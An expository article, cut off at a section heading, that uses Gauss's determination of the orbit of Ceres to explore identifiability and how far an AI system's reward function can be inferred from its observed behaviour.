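# Orbit determination and inverse reinforcement learning: whether three sightings of a planet say anything about how far an AI system's reward function can be inferred from its behaviour

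## What it means for observations to determine an orbit or a goal

In astronomy, orbit determination means calculating a body's path around the Sun from its observed positions in the sky. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an agent's goal from its observed behaviour. Both are inverse problems, because they run an ordinary calculation backwards. Someone who knows a planet's orbit can compute where the planet will appear on a given night, and someone who knows an agent's goal can, under some assumptions, compute how the agent will act.

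Six numbers, called the orbital elements, determine a body's path around the Sun and its place on that path. Each sighting, a dated observation of the body's direction, supplies two angles, so an astronomer needs three sightings to determine the orbit, as the textbook chapter *The Observational Determination of Orbits* (2004) explains. Does a similar count limit what anyone can learn about an AI system's goal by watching its behaviour?

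Whether behaviour reveals an objective matters to AI developers because they can watch a system in only a limited number of situations before release. Afterwards the system is used in other situations, where its behaviour depends partly on an objective that training produced indirectly and nobody wrote down. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a language model's outputs as evidence from which an auditor can reconstruct the objective. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes inference from actions as a leading proposal for checking whether a deployed system is aligned. In its experiments, classifiers identified agents' motivations from their action sequences almost perfectly, but the best combination of classifiers identified the full profile, motivation and belief system together, only 34.0% of the time, with 36 profiles to choose from.

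None of this matters much for copying the agent, since any goal that reproduces the observed behaviour is enough. But to predict what the agent will do after its surroundings change, an observer may need the specific goal the agent has, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) take from economics in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation observed so far and to different behaviour in the next one.

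### Identifiability

Each possible value of the unknowns determines the data that a perfect instrument would record, which gives a map from unknowns to data. The unknowns are *identifiable* when this map is one-to-one, meaning that no two different values give the same data. Identifiability depends on both the model and the kind of measurement, but not on the method of estimation.

A straight line is the easiest example. Suppose a quantity changes steadily with time, $y = a + bt$, and the unknowns are the starting value $a$ and the slope $b$. One reading leaves infinitely many candidates, since a line through a single point can pivot freely. Two readings, $y_1$ at time $t_1$ and $y_2$ at time $t_2$, settle the matter:

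$$b = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{t_2 - t_1}, \qquad a = y_1 - b\,t_1.$$

Two values can determine two unknowns, but having as many values as unknowns is not always enough. It helps to separate four questions: whether there are enough independent values, whether the answer is unique, which special arrangements make the count unreliable, and how measurement error affects the result.

The equations for the line had a single solution because they are linear. Nonlinear equations can have several. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a signal that is the sum of two decaying exponentials, $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$. Decay rates of 1 and 3 produce the same curve as rates of 3 and 1. Small changes to either rate alter the curve, so an observer can rule out every nearby alternative, but not the swapped pair. An unknown is *locally identifiable* if perfect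 data determine it uniquely among nearby values, though distant values may fit equally well. A little outside knowledge, such as which rate is larger, is often enough to choose between the candidates.

A degenerate case is a special arrangement in which the data stop being independent. If the observer takes both readings of the line at the same moment, the denominator $t_2 - t_1$ is zero, and the two readings give only one useful value. Astronomers have a milder form of this problem when sightings are too close together in time.

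The redundancy can also lie in the model itself. Preston and colleagues give the example of $\theta_1 e^{\theta_2 x + \theta_3}$, where doubling $\theta_1$ and subtracting $\ln 2$ from $\theta_3$ leaves the output unchanged. Even a million readings could not separate $\theta_1$ from $\theta_3$. Alsammani (2026) concludes in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* that more data of the same kind cannot fix this problem. Fixing it requires a different measurement, prior knowledge, or a less ambitious question, such as asking only for $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$, which is identifiable here even though $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ are not.

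Noise also limits what the readings can determine. If two readings of the line, at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, carry independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, the error in the slope is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma / |t_2 - t_1|$. Readings a day apart give a slope good to about $1.4\sigma$ per day, and readings ten days apart do ten times better. A short baseline matters most in extrapolation. An observer who takes readings on day 0 and day 1 and predicts the value on day 10 should expect an error of more than $13\sigma$, even though there are as many readings as unknowns and the solution is unique.

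A poorly determined unknown is sometimes harmless. Preston and colleagues consider an output equal to $1 + 1/\theta$, which is 1.01 when $\theta$ is 100 and 1.005 when $\theta$ is 200. An instrument of ordinary precision can barely distinguish these outputs, and the difference in $\theta$ hardly matters for predicting that same output. It may matter a great deal in a new setting where something else depends on $\theta$. The same worry seems right for AI systems, since a feature of the objective that makes no visible difference during testing may be decisive after release.

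### Why too few values are never enough

In any problem, if the data are $q$ numbers that depend continuously on $p$ unknown numbers, the unknowns are free to vary over some region, and $q$ is smaller than $p$, then at least two different sets of values for the unknowns give identical data.

A landscape illustrates the proof for two unknowns and one value. Suppose the unknowns are how far east and how far north a walker is, and the value is her altitude. If the land is flat, every place has the same altitude. Otherwise, a low point and a higher point can be joined by two paths that meet only at their ends. Altitude passes through every intermediate height along each path, so two different places share an altitude, and the walker can't determine her position from an altimeter alone.

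The general case rests on invariance of domain, a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912. By this theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open region of $p$-dimensional space into $p$-dimensional space must fill out another open region. Suppose a continuous map could send an open region of $p$ unknowns to $q$ values, with $q < p$, without giving any two points the same values. Adding $p - q$ zeros to each list of values would give a map into $p$-dimensional space that is still continuous and one-to-one. But its results would all lie in a flat slice that contains no open region, which contradicts the theorem.

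Continuity matters here because without it, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their decimal digits, then recover both exactly. This trick needs infinitely precise data, because a tiny error near a rollover from 0.999… to 1.000… scrambles both numbers.

The dimension argument shows that a unique answer requires at least as many values as unknowns, but having that many doesn't guarantee one. Two simultaneous readings of the line meet the requirement but don't give a unique answer, and neither do a million readings of the redundant exponential.

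### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

A simple example is a warehouse robot that is always at either a charger or a shelf. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. The robot's *environment* consists of these two places (the *states*), the two actions, and the probability that each action leads to each state. Here every move succeeds. If the wheels slipped one time in five, a move would have a 0.8 probability of reaching the other place and a 0.2 probability of leaving the robot where it was.

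A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. In this example, the robot receives 1 for each step at the shelf and 0 for each step at the charger. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One policy is to go to the shelf and stay there.

The usual way to compare policies is to add up their rewards over time, shrinking later ones by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. A robot that starts at the shelf and stays there collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it starts at the charger and moves to the shelf, it collects nothing on the first step and then the same rewards one step later, for a total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. These two totals make up the policy's *value function*, which gives the discounted reward the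 agent can expect from each state onward. Staying at the charger forever is worth 0, so going to the shelf is better.

Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under that name in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Cao and colleagues trace the idea to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the control policy that minimises it. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

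For identifiability, the unknown is the reward function and the perfect data are the whole policy. This idealisation is generous but not absurd, because if the robot visits each place repeatedly, an observer can tally how often it takes each action there, and the tallies converge on the policy. Inferring the reward function from the policy then depends on a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's reward function leads to its actions. For instance, the observer might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it takes better actions more often than worse ones.

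Russell already saw that observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. The reward functions that would produce the behaviour are called *compatible rewards*. If the agent is assumed to act optimally, they include a reward of zero everywhere.

The dimension argument explains this only for some behavioural models. If the charger's reward rises gradually from 0 while the shelf's stays at 1, a robot that always acts optimally behaves the same way until the charger's reward passes 1, when it switches from preferring the shelf to preferring the charger. The map from rewards to actions is therefore discontinuous, and a theorem about continuous maps does not apply to it. A cruder counting argument does apply, because there are infinitely many reward functions and the robot has only four deterministic policies. An agent whose action probabilities change smoothly with its rewards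 is a much closer match to the planetary problem.

### Three senses of "bound"

The claim that orbit determination "bounds" reward inference could mean three rather different things.

The comparison could mean that a limit on inferring rewards follows logically from a limit on determining orbits. A proof would have to show that any method for inferring a reward function from a certain amount of behaviour could also compute an orbit from two sightings. Since two sightings are too few to determine an orbit, no such method could exist. A search of both literatures found no published proof of this kind. The closest paper is *Space Objects Maneuvering Prediction via Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which applies IRL to satellites that fire their engines to hold position. It treats the satellites' orbits as the behaviour to explain and does not derive a limit on reward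 inference from them.

Alternatively, some general theorem might cover both problems. The dimension argument does so wherever the behavioural model is continuous. A stronger candidate is Sontag's theorem in *For Differential Equations with r Parameters, 2r+1 Experiments Are Enough for Identification*. It applies to systems that depend on $r$ unknowns through analytic functions (those that a convergent power series describes around each point). If measurements are exact, $2r+1$ randomly chosen experiments, or thirteen for six unknowns, separate every pair of values that any experiment could separate. The theorem gives no guarantee for two reward functions that yield the same policy in the only environment available, because no experiment there can distinguish them.

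There are theorems about inference from behaviour, but they don't come from astronomy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from the mathematics of cause and effect. In one of its examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and observers know both the outcome it maximises and the full effects of each treatment on its present patients. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two different internal models of the world fit every observation equally well. In one, the treatments succeed for these new patients with probabilities 1/5 and 4/5, and in the other with probabilities 4/5 and 2/5. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned. Observers can't determine that from its past behaviour, so they can't predict its choice even though they know its goal.

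The remaining sense is analogy, which is the weakest and the easiest to defend. In two centuries of work on orbits, astronomers have become familiar with insufficient data, multiple solutions, degenerate geometry and the growth of small errors, and each of these has a plausible counterpart for rewards. The analogy can suggest where to look for a limit, but any actual limit needs its own proof. The analogy also has an obvious weakness in the model that links the unknown to the observations. Astronomers use Newton's law of gravitation to get from a planet's orbit to its sightings, and they have tested that law on a great many bodies. The behavioural model that links an agent's reward function to its behaviour is usually a guess. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumption of optimal behaviour among the weaknesses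 of classical IRL. If the guess is wrong, even perfect data can lead to the wrong reward function.

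## Ceres, 1801: three sightings and six orbital elements

On 1 January 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, an astronomer in Palermo who was compiling a star catalogue, recorded a faint star in the constellation Taurus. He measured every star on at least four nights, and by the second night this one had moved. He announced it as a comet but wrote to his friend Barnaba Oriani in Milan that it might be "something better than a comet" (Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*). He was right, as Ceres, the name he gave it, orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, where several astronomers had expected to find a planet.

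Piazzi followed Ceres until 11 February, when illness, bad weather and the approach of the Sun stopped him. His sightings covered 41 days and about three degrees of sky. To find Ceres again once it had moved clear of the Sun, astronomers had to calculate where to look. Johann Elert Bode in Berlin calculated a circular orbit at a distance taken from a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, and found that it agreed with Piazzi's data. Johann Karl Burckhardt in Paris fitted a circle and then an ellipse. Astronomers searched through August without success, and some began to doubt that Ceres existed.

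Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was 24, took up the problem when a German journal published Piazzi's positions in September. His orbit put Ceres in quite a different part of the sky from the earlier orbits. On 7 December the journal's editor, Franz Xaver von Zach, recorded a suspicious object close to where Gauss had predicted. Because of clouds, he could not confirm until 31 December that it had moved. Wilhelm Olbers found it independently two days later. The earlier orbits had fitted six weeks of sightings tolerably well but predicted the December position poorly.

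Gauss started from three of Piazzi's sightings, but accounts differ on which three. Abdulle and Wanner (2002), in *200 years of least squares method*, give 2 January, 22 January and 11 February. A student paper, Weiss's *Gauss and Ceres* (1999), gives 1 January, 21 January and 11 February. Gauss's description of his early method, *Summary Overview of the Method Applied to the Determination of the Orbits*, puts the first and last sightings 41 days apart. That fits a start on 1 January, but he may have been describing a later version of the calculation. In both accounts the middle sighting is about halfway between the other two, which makes his approximations more accurate. Gauss then repeated the calculation with other dates and checked each orbit against the remaining sightings.

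### Seven unknowns, less one

Two of the six orbital elements describe the ellipse's size and shape. The *semi-major axis* is half its longest diameter, and the *eccentricity* measures how far it departs from a circle. Three more orient the ellipse in space. The *inclination* is its tilt against the plane of the Earth's orbit. The *longitude of the ascending node* is the direction, seen from the Sun, in which the body crosses that plane going north, and the *argument of perihelion* is the angle from that direction to the point of the orbit nearest the Sun. The sixth element, the *mean longitude* at a chosen date, determines where the body is on its path.

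Gauss published his mature method in 1809, in *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun*. He admits in the preface that it hardly resembled the method he had first used for Ceres. He counts seven unknowns in a body's motion around the Sun, including its mass. Mass matters because the body also pulls on the Sun, so a heavier body completes the same orbit slightly faster. Gauss dropped mass because its effect is negligible for a small body. Three dated sightings, each giving a longitude and a latitude, will in general determine the remaining six unknowns.

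One of Gauss's procedures also shows why two sightings are too few. Each sighting gives the body's direction but not its distance from the Earth, so the astronomer guesses a distance for each. The two guesses put the body at two points in space, and those points and the time between the sightings give an orbit. This orbit reproduces both sightings exactly, whatever distances the astronomer guessed, so two sightings leave both distances undetermined.

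A third sighting gives two more angles. The astronomer can compute where the guessed orbit would put the body on the third date, compare this with where it appeared, and adjust the two distances until both angles match. This method is complete in principle but hopeless in practice without a decent first guess, and Gauss described searching by blind trial as almost intolerable labour. His main achievement was finding a way to get the first guess from the sightings.

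### From three directions to one distance

Each sighting defined a line from the Earth through Ceres. Astronomers knew the Earth's orbit, so they could place all three lines in space, but they didn't know how far along each line Ceres was.

If the Sun exerted no gravity, the Earth and Ceres would both move in straight lines at constant speed, so Ceres would also move in a straight line relative to the Earth. On the sky it would follow a great circle, the closest thing to a straight line on a sphere. Real sightings depart from a great circle because the Sun accelerates both bodies, the more distant one less. The bend in the apparent path therefore depends on Ceres's distance from the Sun. It also depends on Ceres's distance from the Earth, since the same sideways displacement looks smaller from farther away.

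The bend is easy to find in Piazzi's data. The sighting of 21 January lies about 0.92° from the great circle through those of 1 January and 11 February, as calculated from the positions that Abdulle and Wanner reprint.

To turn the bend into a distance, write $\mathbf{q}_1, \mathbf{q}_2, \mathbf{q}_3$ for the Earth's positions relative to the Sun on the three dates, $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \mathbf{u}_3$ for the observed directions (arrows of length 1), and $\rho_1, \rho_2, \rho_3$ for the unknown distances from the Earth. The body's positions relative to the Sun are then

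$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{q}_i + \rho_i \mathbf{u}_i .$$

An orbit lies in a plane through the Sun, so the second position is a linear combination of the first and third, $\mathbf{r}_2 = c_1\mathbf{r}_1 + c_3\mathbf{r}_3$. Each coefficient is a ratio of two triangle areas. The coefficient $c_1$ is the area of the triangle formed by the Sun and the second and third positions, divided by the area of the one formed by the Sun and the first and third.

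Kepler's second law now brings in the dates. The line from the Sun to the body sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and over a short stretch of orbit each swept area is only a little larger than the corresponding triangle. If the sightings are equally spaced, $\tau$ days apart, both coefficients are close to one half. If they were exactly one half, the three positions would lie on a straight line. The Sun's pull curves the path, which makes them slightly larger:

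$$c_1 \approx c_3 \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k^2\tau^2}{2r^3}\right),$$

where $k^2$ measures the strength of the Sun's gravity and $r$ is the body's distance from the Sun at the middle sighting. The same relation holds for the Earth, with its own distance $q$ in place of $r$.

Two of the three unknown distances drop out if the astronomer looks only at displacements perpendicular to both outer sightlines. Let $\mathbf{n}$ be an arrow in that perpendicular direction. Moving the body along the first or third sightline does not change its position in the direction of $\mathbf{n}$, so $\rho_1$ and $\rho_3$ disappear. After substituting the approximations for the body and for the Earth, what remains is

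$$\rho_2\,(\mathbf{u}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}) \approx -\frac{k^2\tau^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{q^3} - \frac{1}{r^3}\right)(\mathbf{q}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}).$$

On the left, $\mathbf{u}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}$ measures the bend, meaning how far the middle sighting is from the great circle through the other two. The right side contains the difference between the effects of the Sun's gravity at the Earth's distance and at the body's. The astronomer knows every quantity except $\rho_2$ and $r$. Gauss regarded his own version of this equation as the foundation of the whole method.

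The triangle formed by the Sun, the Earth and the body gives a second equation. The astronomer knows the distance from the Sun to the Earth and the angle at the Earth, so $\rho_2$ determines $r$. Solving the two equations for these two unknowns gives the middle distance.

The astronomer can then use the middle distance to calculate the two outer distances, which place the body at two points in space. Those points and the time between them give all six elements. This first orbit is approximate because the coefficients were approximate. The astronomer can use it to calculate better coefficients and then a better orbit, and repeat this until the numbers stop changing. Gauss found that two or three rounds were usually enough when the body had moved only a little way around the Sun.

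Setting both coefficients to exactly one half would be simpler, but it treats the body as moving in a straight line and drops the $1/r^3$ term. Gauss noticed that bringing the sightings closer together doesn't reduce the resulting proportional error in the distance, because both sides of the equation shrink together. For Ceres, about 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, the calculated distance would be about 5% too large. For a body 1.45 times as far out as the Earth, it would be about 50% too large.

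The observer's position matters as much as the number of sightings. Seen from the Sun, a planet would always appear to move along a great circle, because its orbit lies in a plane through the Sun. Three sightings from there would give only five independent numbers: two for the orientation of the plane and one for the planet's place within it on each date. Astronomers observed from the moving Earth, whose orbit they already knew. This gave them a series of viewpoints away from the Sun and a known length against which to measure the unknown ones.

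### Two orbits that fit the same sightings

Gauss knew that the equations could have more than one solution. Gronchi (2009), in *Multiple Solutions in Preliminary Orbit Determination from Three Observations*, puts them in a form that makes the solutions easy to count. Dropping the subscript from the middle distance, they are

$$r^2 = q^2 + \rho^2 + 2q\rho\cos\epsilon, \qquad C\,\frac{\rho}{q} = \gamma - \frac{q^3}{r^3}.$$

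The first equation describes the triangle. The angle $\epsilon$, called the co-elongation, lies between the direction of the body and the direction directly away from the Sun. The second is the equation for the bend, where the number $C$ combines everything the astronomer can compute from the sightings. The number $\gamma$ is 1 for an observer at the centre of the Earth.

Take the Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit of length, so that $q = 1$, and set $\gamma = 1$. Suppose that $\epsilon = 120°$, so the body appears 60° from the Sun, and that the three sightings give $C = 0.4038$. Since $\cos 120° = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, the equations become

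$$r^2 = 1 + \rho^2 - \rho, \qquad 0.4038\,\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{r^3}.$$

A distance of 2 from the Earth gives $r^2 = 3$ and $r = 1.732$. The right-hand side of the second equation is then $1 - 1/5.196 = 0.808$, which matches $0.4038 \times 2$. But a distance of 1.659 also satisfies both equations.

| Distance from the Earth, $\rho$ | Distance from the Sun, $r$ | $0.4038\,\rho$ | $1 - 1/r^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
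| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.659 | 1.447 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| 2.000 | 1.732 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The first row is a false solution that appears whatever the sightings are, and an astronomer can discard it at once. As Gauss explained, the equations require only that the body lie on the three sightlines and obey Kepler's laws. The Earth meets both conditions, because every sightline starts at the Earth and the Earth orbits the Sun.

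The other two solutions are physically possible, and each leads to its own set of six elements. In the terms introduced earlier, the orbit is locally identifiable but not identifiable. The sightings rule out a body at a distance of 1.9 or 2.1, but they can't distinguish 2.000 from 1.659. Gauss's remedy was to wait for a later sighting, because two different orbits will eventually put the body in different places. Waiting does not help distinguish reward functions that lead to the same policy.

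Eliminating $\rho$ from the two equations leaves an eighth-degree polynomial in $r$ with only four terms, those in $r^8$, $r^6$, $r^3$ and the constant. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as there are sign changes between its successive terms. Four terms allow at most three sign changes, so there are at most three positive roots. When $\gamma = 1$, one of these corresponds to the Earth's own orbit, which leaves at most two genuine candidates.

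In 1910 the astronomer Carl Charlier worked out when three sightings allow two solutions. If the measurements contain no error, the answer depends only on where the body is relative to the Sun and the Earth. Charlier drew two curves in the plane containing all three. One is the circle around the Sun that passes through the Earth. The other, the *limiting curve*, has a loop inside the circle and two branches outside it that extend to infinity. The curves divide the plane into four regions. The solution is unique if the body is in either of two of these regions, but in the other two there is a second solution in the same region as the body. Bodies seen nearly opposite the Sun always have a unique solution.

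Gronchi's derivation also gives a simple numerical test. When $\gamma = 1$ and there is at least one genuine solution, there is exactly one if $C(C - 3\cos\epsilon)$ is negative and two if it is positive. In the worked example the value is $0.4038 \times 1.9038$, or about 0.77, so there are two. For Piazzi's sightings the value is negative, so Gauss had a unique solution, partly because of where Ceres happened to be. On 21 January 1801 Ceres was about 112° from the Sun in the sky, which makes $\epsilon$ about 68° and $3\cos\epsilon$ about 1.1, while $C$ was only about 0.4.

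Observers stand on the surface of a rotating Earth, and allowing for this changes $\gamma$ from 1 to a value that depends on the sightings. Gronchi extended Charlier's theory to this case and found that there can be up to three solutions. This is because the false solution, the Earth's own orbit, no longer satisfies the equations exactly once $\gamma$ differs from 1, and its root can move to a small positive distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 0.4$ and a body directly opposite the Sun, the root moves to about 0.004, roughly one and a half times the Moon's distance. Whether other solutions fit the sightings then depends on $\gamma$ as well as on the body's position, so Charlier's single map no longer covers every case.

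Errors can also remove solutions. Along the line of sight in the worked example, no distance gives $C$ above about 0.410. If measurement error raised $C$ by 2%, from 0.404 to 0.412, the equations would have no genuine solution, even though the sightings came from a real body. As $C$ rises to the limit, the two candidates merge. Near that point, a tiny error shifts both a long way.

### Orbits in the plane of the Earth's orbit

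Gauss also identified a degenerate case. If a body orbits in exactly the same plane as the Earth, its latitude is zero in every sighting, so the three latitudes show only that the planes coincide. This fixes the inclination at zero and leaves the node undefined, because the two planes do not cross in a line. Four unknowns remain: the size and shape of the ellipse, the direction of its perihelion, and the body's place on it. The three longitudes supply only three numbers, so infinitely many orbits fit the sightings, and the astronomer needs a fourth sighting.

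The equation for the bend fails in the same situation. All three sightlines and the Sun lie in one plane. The direction $\mathbf{n}$ is perpendicular to this plane, so $\mathbf{u}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{q}_2\cdot\mathbf{n}$ are both zero. The equation reduces to $0 = 0$, which every distance satisfies. This can also happen with a tilted orbit, if the body's apparent path runs along a great circle that passes through the Sun. Gauss advised astronomers to avoid sightings that came close to this arrangement.

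Gauss didn't expect any real orbit to lie exactly in the plane of the Earth's, but orbits close to that plane cause trouble in practice. Six numbers are formally enough to determine them, but ordinary errors make the latitudes nearly useless because the latitudes are so small. Other things being equal, an orbit tilted by 0.1° gives latitudes about a hundred times smaller than one tilted by 10.6°, as Ceres's orbit is. An error of a few arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) is therefore about a hundred times larger relative to the latitude. For orbits with so little tilt, Gauss used four sightings, taking both longitude and latitude from two of them and only longitude from the other two. That still gives six numbers, but only two of them are latitudes, instead of three.

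The number of data and the number of unknowns are the same whether the tilt is 0.1° or 10°, so detecting the problem requires checking how much each datum changes with each unknown.

### Short arcs

The same difficulty arises when the sightings are too close together in time. The bend in the apparent path grows with the square of the interval (the factor $\tau^2$ in the equation). Over Piazzi's 41 days, the bend was 0.92°, or about 3,300 arcseconds. An error of 5 arcseconds in the measured bend changes $C$, and with it the calculated distance, by about 0.15%.

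If Piazzi had made only three sightings, two days apart, the bend would have been about a hundred times smaller, roughly 30 arcseconds. The same 5-arcsecond error would then have changed the distance by about 16%.

Gauss saw that his approximations improve as the sightings get closer together, but that small errors then distort the elements more. If the sightings are very far apart, the first approximation may be too crude to improve. He gave no general rule for choosing the interval and recommended relying on experience. His examples show that a wide range of intervals can work. Sightings spanning 22 days were enough for an accurate orbit of the asteroid Juno, and the method also succeeded with sightings of Ceres spread over 260 days.

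Modern surveys often produce much shorter arcs. Astronomers may photograph a moving object several times in one night and then lose track of it. They can usually get four numbers from such an arc: two angles and their rates of change. The distance and its rate of change remain unknown. Two arcs of the same body, however, supply eight numbers, more than the six an orbit requires.

Arcs are difficult to join when months or years separate them. Gronchi (2021), in *Orbit determination with the Keplerian integrals*, reviews methods that use conservation laws. Quantities such as energy and angular momentum stay constant along an orbit, so their values at the first arc must equal their values at the second. Energy gives one equation and the three components of angular momentum give three more, which matches the four unknowns, a distance and its rate of change for each arc. One of Gronchi's methods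 reduces the conservation laws to a single ninth-degree polynomial equation and can attempt to link arcs more than a full revolution apart. Another method joins three arcs.

An orbit that fits all the sightings so far can still give a poor prediction years ahead. A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 18 February 2025, NASA put the probability that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, further sightings had reduced this to 0.004%, though the asteroid's orbit had not changed. The orbits that fitted the early data placed the asteroid somewhere along a long strip of space on the predicted date, and the Earth lay inside that strip. As more sightings shrank the strip, the Earth at first took up a larger share of it, so the probability rose. Then the strip shrank until the Earth was outside it, and the probability fell sharply.

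### Why Gauss wanted more than three sightings

Gauss recommended collecting as many good sightings as possible and choosing the orbital elements that agree best with all of them, even if they match none perfectly. Instruments and human senses are imperfect, so an orbit computed from the minimum of six numbers may contain considerable errors even when it reproduces all three sightings exactly.

His early procedure for this was partly informal. He fitted an orbit to three sightings, checked how far it missed the others, shifted the three chosen positions slightly to reduce the misses, and fitted again. He wrote that the best shifts could be calculated, but that "a certain instinct will always be just as sure a guide".

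The systematic version is the method of *least squares*, which selects the elements that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed positions. Gauss later justified it by probability. If errors follow a bell curve, the least-squares elements make the observed data most probable. Abdulle and Wanner conclude that Gauss did not use least squares for his first orbits of Ceres, and applied the method only after it had been found again and more sightings became available. In Weiss's account, Gauss used least squares from the start.

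Abdulle and Wanner also ran the modern calculation on Piazzi's 19 complete positions, which give 38 numbers for the six unknowns. The results can be compared with the elements Gauss had reached by December 1801 from the same observations.

| Element | Gauss, December 1801 | Abdulle and Wanner's least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-major axis (Earth's = 1) | 2.764 | 2.785 |
| Eccentricity | 0.082 | 0.069 |
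| Inclination | 10°36′ | 10°36′ |
| Longitude of the ascending node | 81°02′ | 80°55′ |
| Argument of perihelion | 65°52′ | 57°17′ |
| Mean longitude, 31 December 1800 | 77°54′ | 75°48′ |

The two orbits agree on the inclination to within an arcminute, but their perihelia differ by more than 8°. Piazzi saw Ceres for 41 days of an orbit that takes about 4.6 years. Such a short stretch fixes the plane of the orbit well, but it constrains the position of the closest point to the Sun much less, because the ellipse is nearly circular and an error in the perihelion can partly offset errors in the eccentricity and the mean longitude. Foderà Serio and colleagues note that Gauss's elements agree well with modern values, so the least-squares fit is probably less accurate about the shape of the orbit, although it uses 38 numbers. Extra sightings from the same six weeks average out some of the error,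 but they can't replace sightings from another part of the orbit.

Surplus data can also test the assumptions behind an orbit, which matters at least as much for the comparison with reward functions. With six unknowns and six numbers, an astronomer can usually find an orbit that fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that those assumptions are correct. Three sightings may belong to different objects, as Gronchi mentions, and the equations may still yield an orbit. A fourth sighting can expose the mistake, because the first three have already fixed all six unknowns and none can be adjusted to fit the new position. Von Zach made a check of this kind in December 1801. Gauss had calculated his elements from sightings that ended in February, and ten months later Ceres was close to the position calculated from them.

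## How many measurements are needed when less is known in advance

Gauss could determine the orbit of Ceres from three sightings because he knew the date of each one and where the Earth was on that date, and he assumed Newton's law of gravitation. An astronomer who doesn't know the dates needs more sightings, but one who doesn't know the law has a different kind of problem, which can't be settled by counting sightings.

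### Sightings without dates

If a record gives the observer's position and the body's direction for each sighting, but no date, the astronomer has a set of lines in space and must find an ellipse (or another conic section) that meets every line and has the Sun at one focus. Huang, Leykin and Mancini (2025), in *Projective Plane Subdivision Method For Initial Orbit Determination*, confirm that five lines are the fewest that leave a finite number of solutions, apart from special arrangements. Their method suits observers with unreliable clocks. It also avoids the need in classical methods to correct each date for the time light takes to arrive, which depends on a distance that is unknown at the start.

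Without dates, the body's position at a chosen date is no longer one of the unknowns, which leaves five orbital elements. However, each sighting now adds an unknown, the body's position on the ellipse at that moment. If the dates were known, any one of these positions would give all the others through Kepler's laws. Without them the positions are independent, so $n$ sightings supply $2n$ angles for $5 + n$ unknowns. Three sightings give six angles for eight unknowns, four give eight for nine, and five give ten for ten.

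Huang and colleagues start by guessing the plane of the orbit, which takes two angles. Each line of sight crosses that plane at one point, and five points in a plane normally determine a single conic. The Sun must lie at a focus of this conic, which gives two equations for the two guessed angles.

These equations have 66 complex solutions, a number that Mancini, Duff and colleagues (2023) had already found by a different method. Most of the 66 involve imaginary numbers and don't describe an orbit. In one simulation of a satellite in a nearly circular orbit around the Earth, only three solutions were real orbits, and a sixth line of sight identified the right one. A very elongated orbit left 11 real solutions, and a sixth line eliminated ten of them. An astronomer can sometimes rule out a candidate without more sightings, for example because it runs through the planet or puts the body behind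 the observer. Even then, the astronomer can't tell from undated lines which way the body travels around the orbit.

Extra knowledge can bring the number of sightings needed back down. If the orbit is known to be circular, the only unknowns apart from the body's position on it are the radius and two angles of tilt, so three undated sightings are enough to leave at most 12 solutions.

| Each measurement gives | Dates | Assumed shape | Measurements required |
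|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Yes | Any conic | 3 |
| Direction | No | Any conic | 5 |
| Direction | No | Circle | 3 |
| Position in space | Yes | Any conic | 2 |
| Position in space | No | Any conic | 3 |

An assumption that replaces data can also be wrong. When Mancini and colleagues fitted a circle to three sightings of the very elongated orbit, four of the 12 solutions were real, so a circle could match all three sightings exactly. They could detect the mistake only by checking against sightings they had left out of the calculation. For the satellite with a nearly circular orbit, the assumption did little harm. With exact sightings, it put the semi-major axis off by about 2.4 km in 7,081, and with noisy sightings in an awkward arrangement, it gave better results than the general model.

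Outside knowledge may be necessary even when the dates are available. In *Refining GLSDC for Orbit Determination*, Abhijeet, Appana and colleagues (2026) studied noisy sightings over a short arc of a Molniya orbit, an elongated path around the Earth. They started from a grid of guessed distances and refined each guess by least squares. This produced ellipses that would bring the satellite down into the atmosphere, stable ellipses, much larger ellipses, and hyperbolas that escape the Earth, all of which fitted the sightings about equally well. Restricting the search to Molniya-like orbits left a sensible answer, but they warn that this selects a family of orbits and does not prove the answer is unique.

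### Why $2r+1$ experiments are enough

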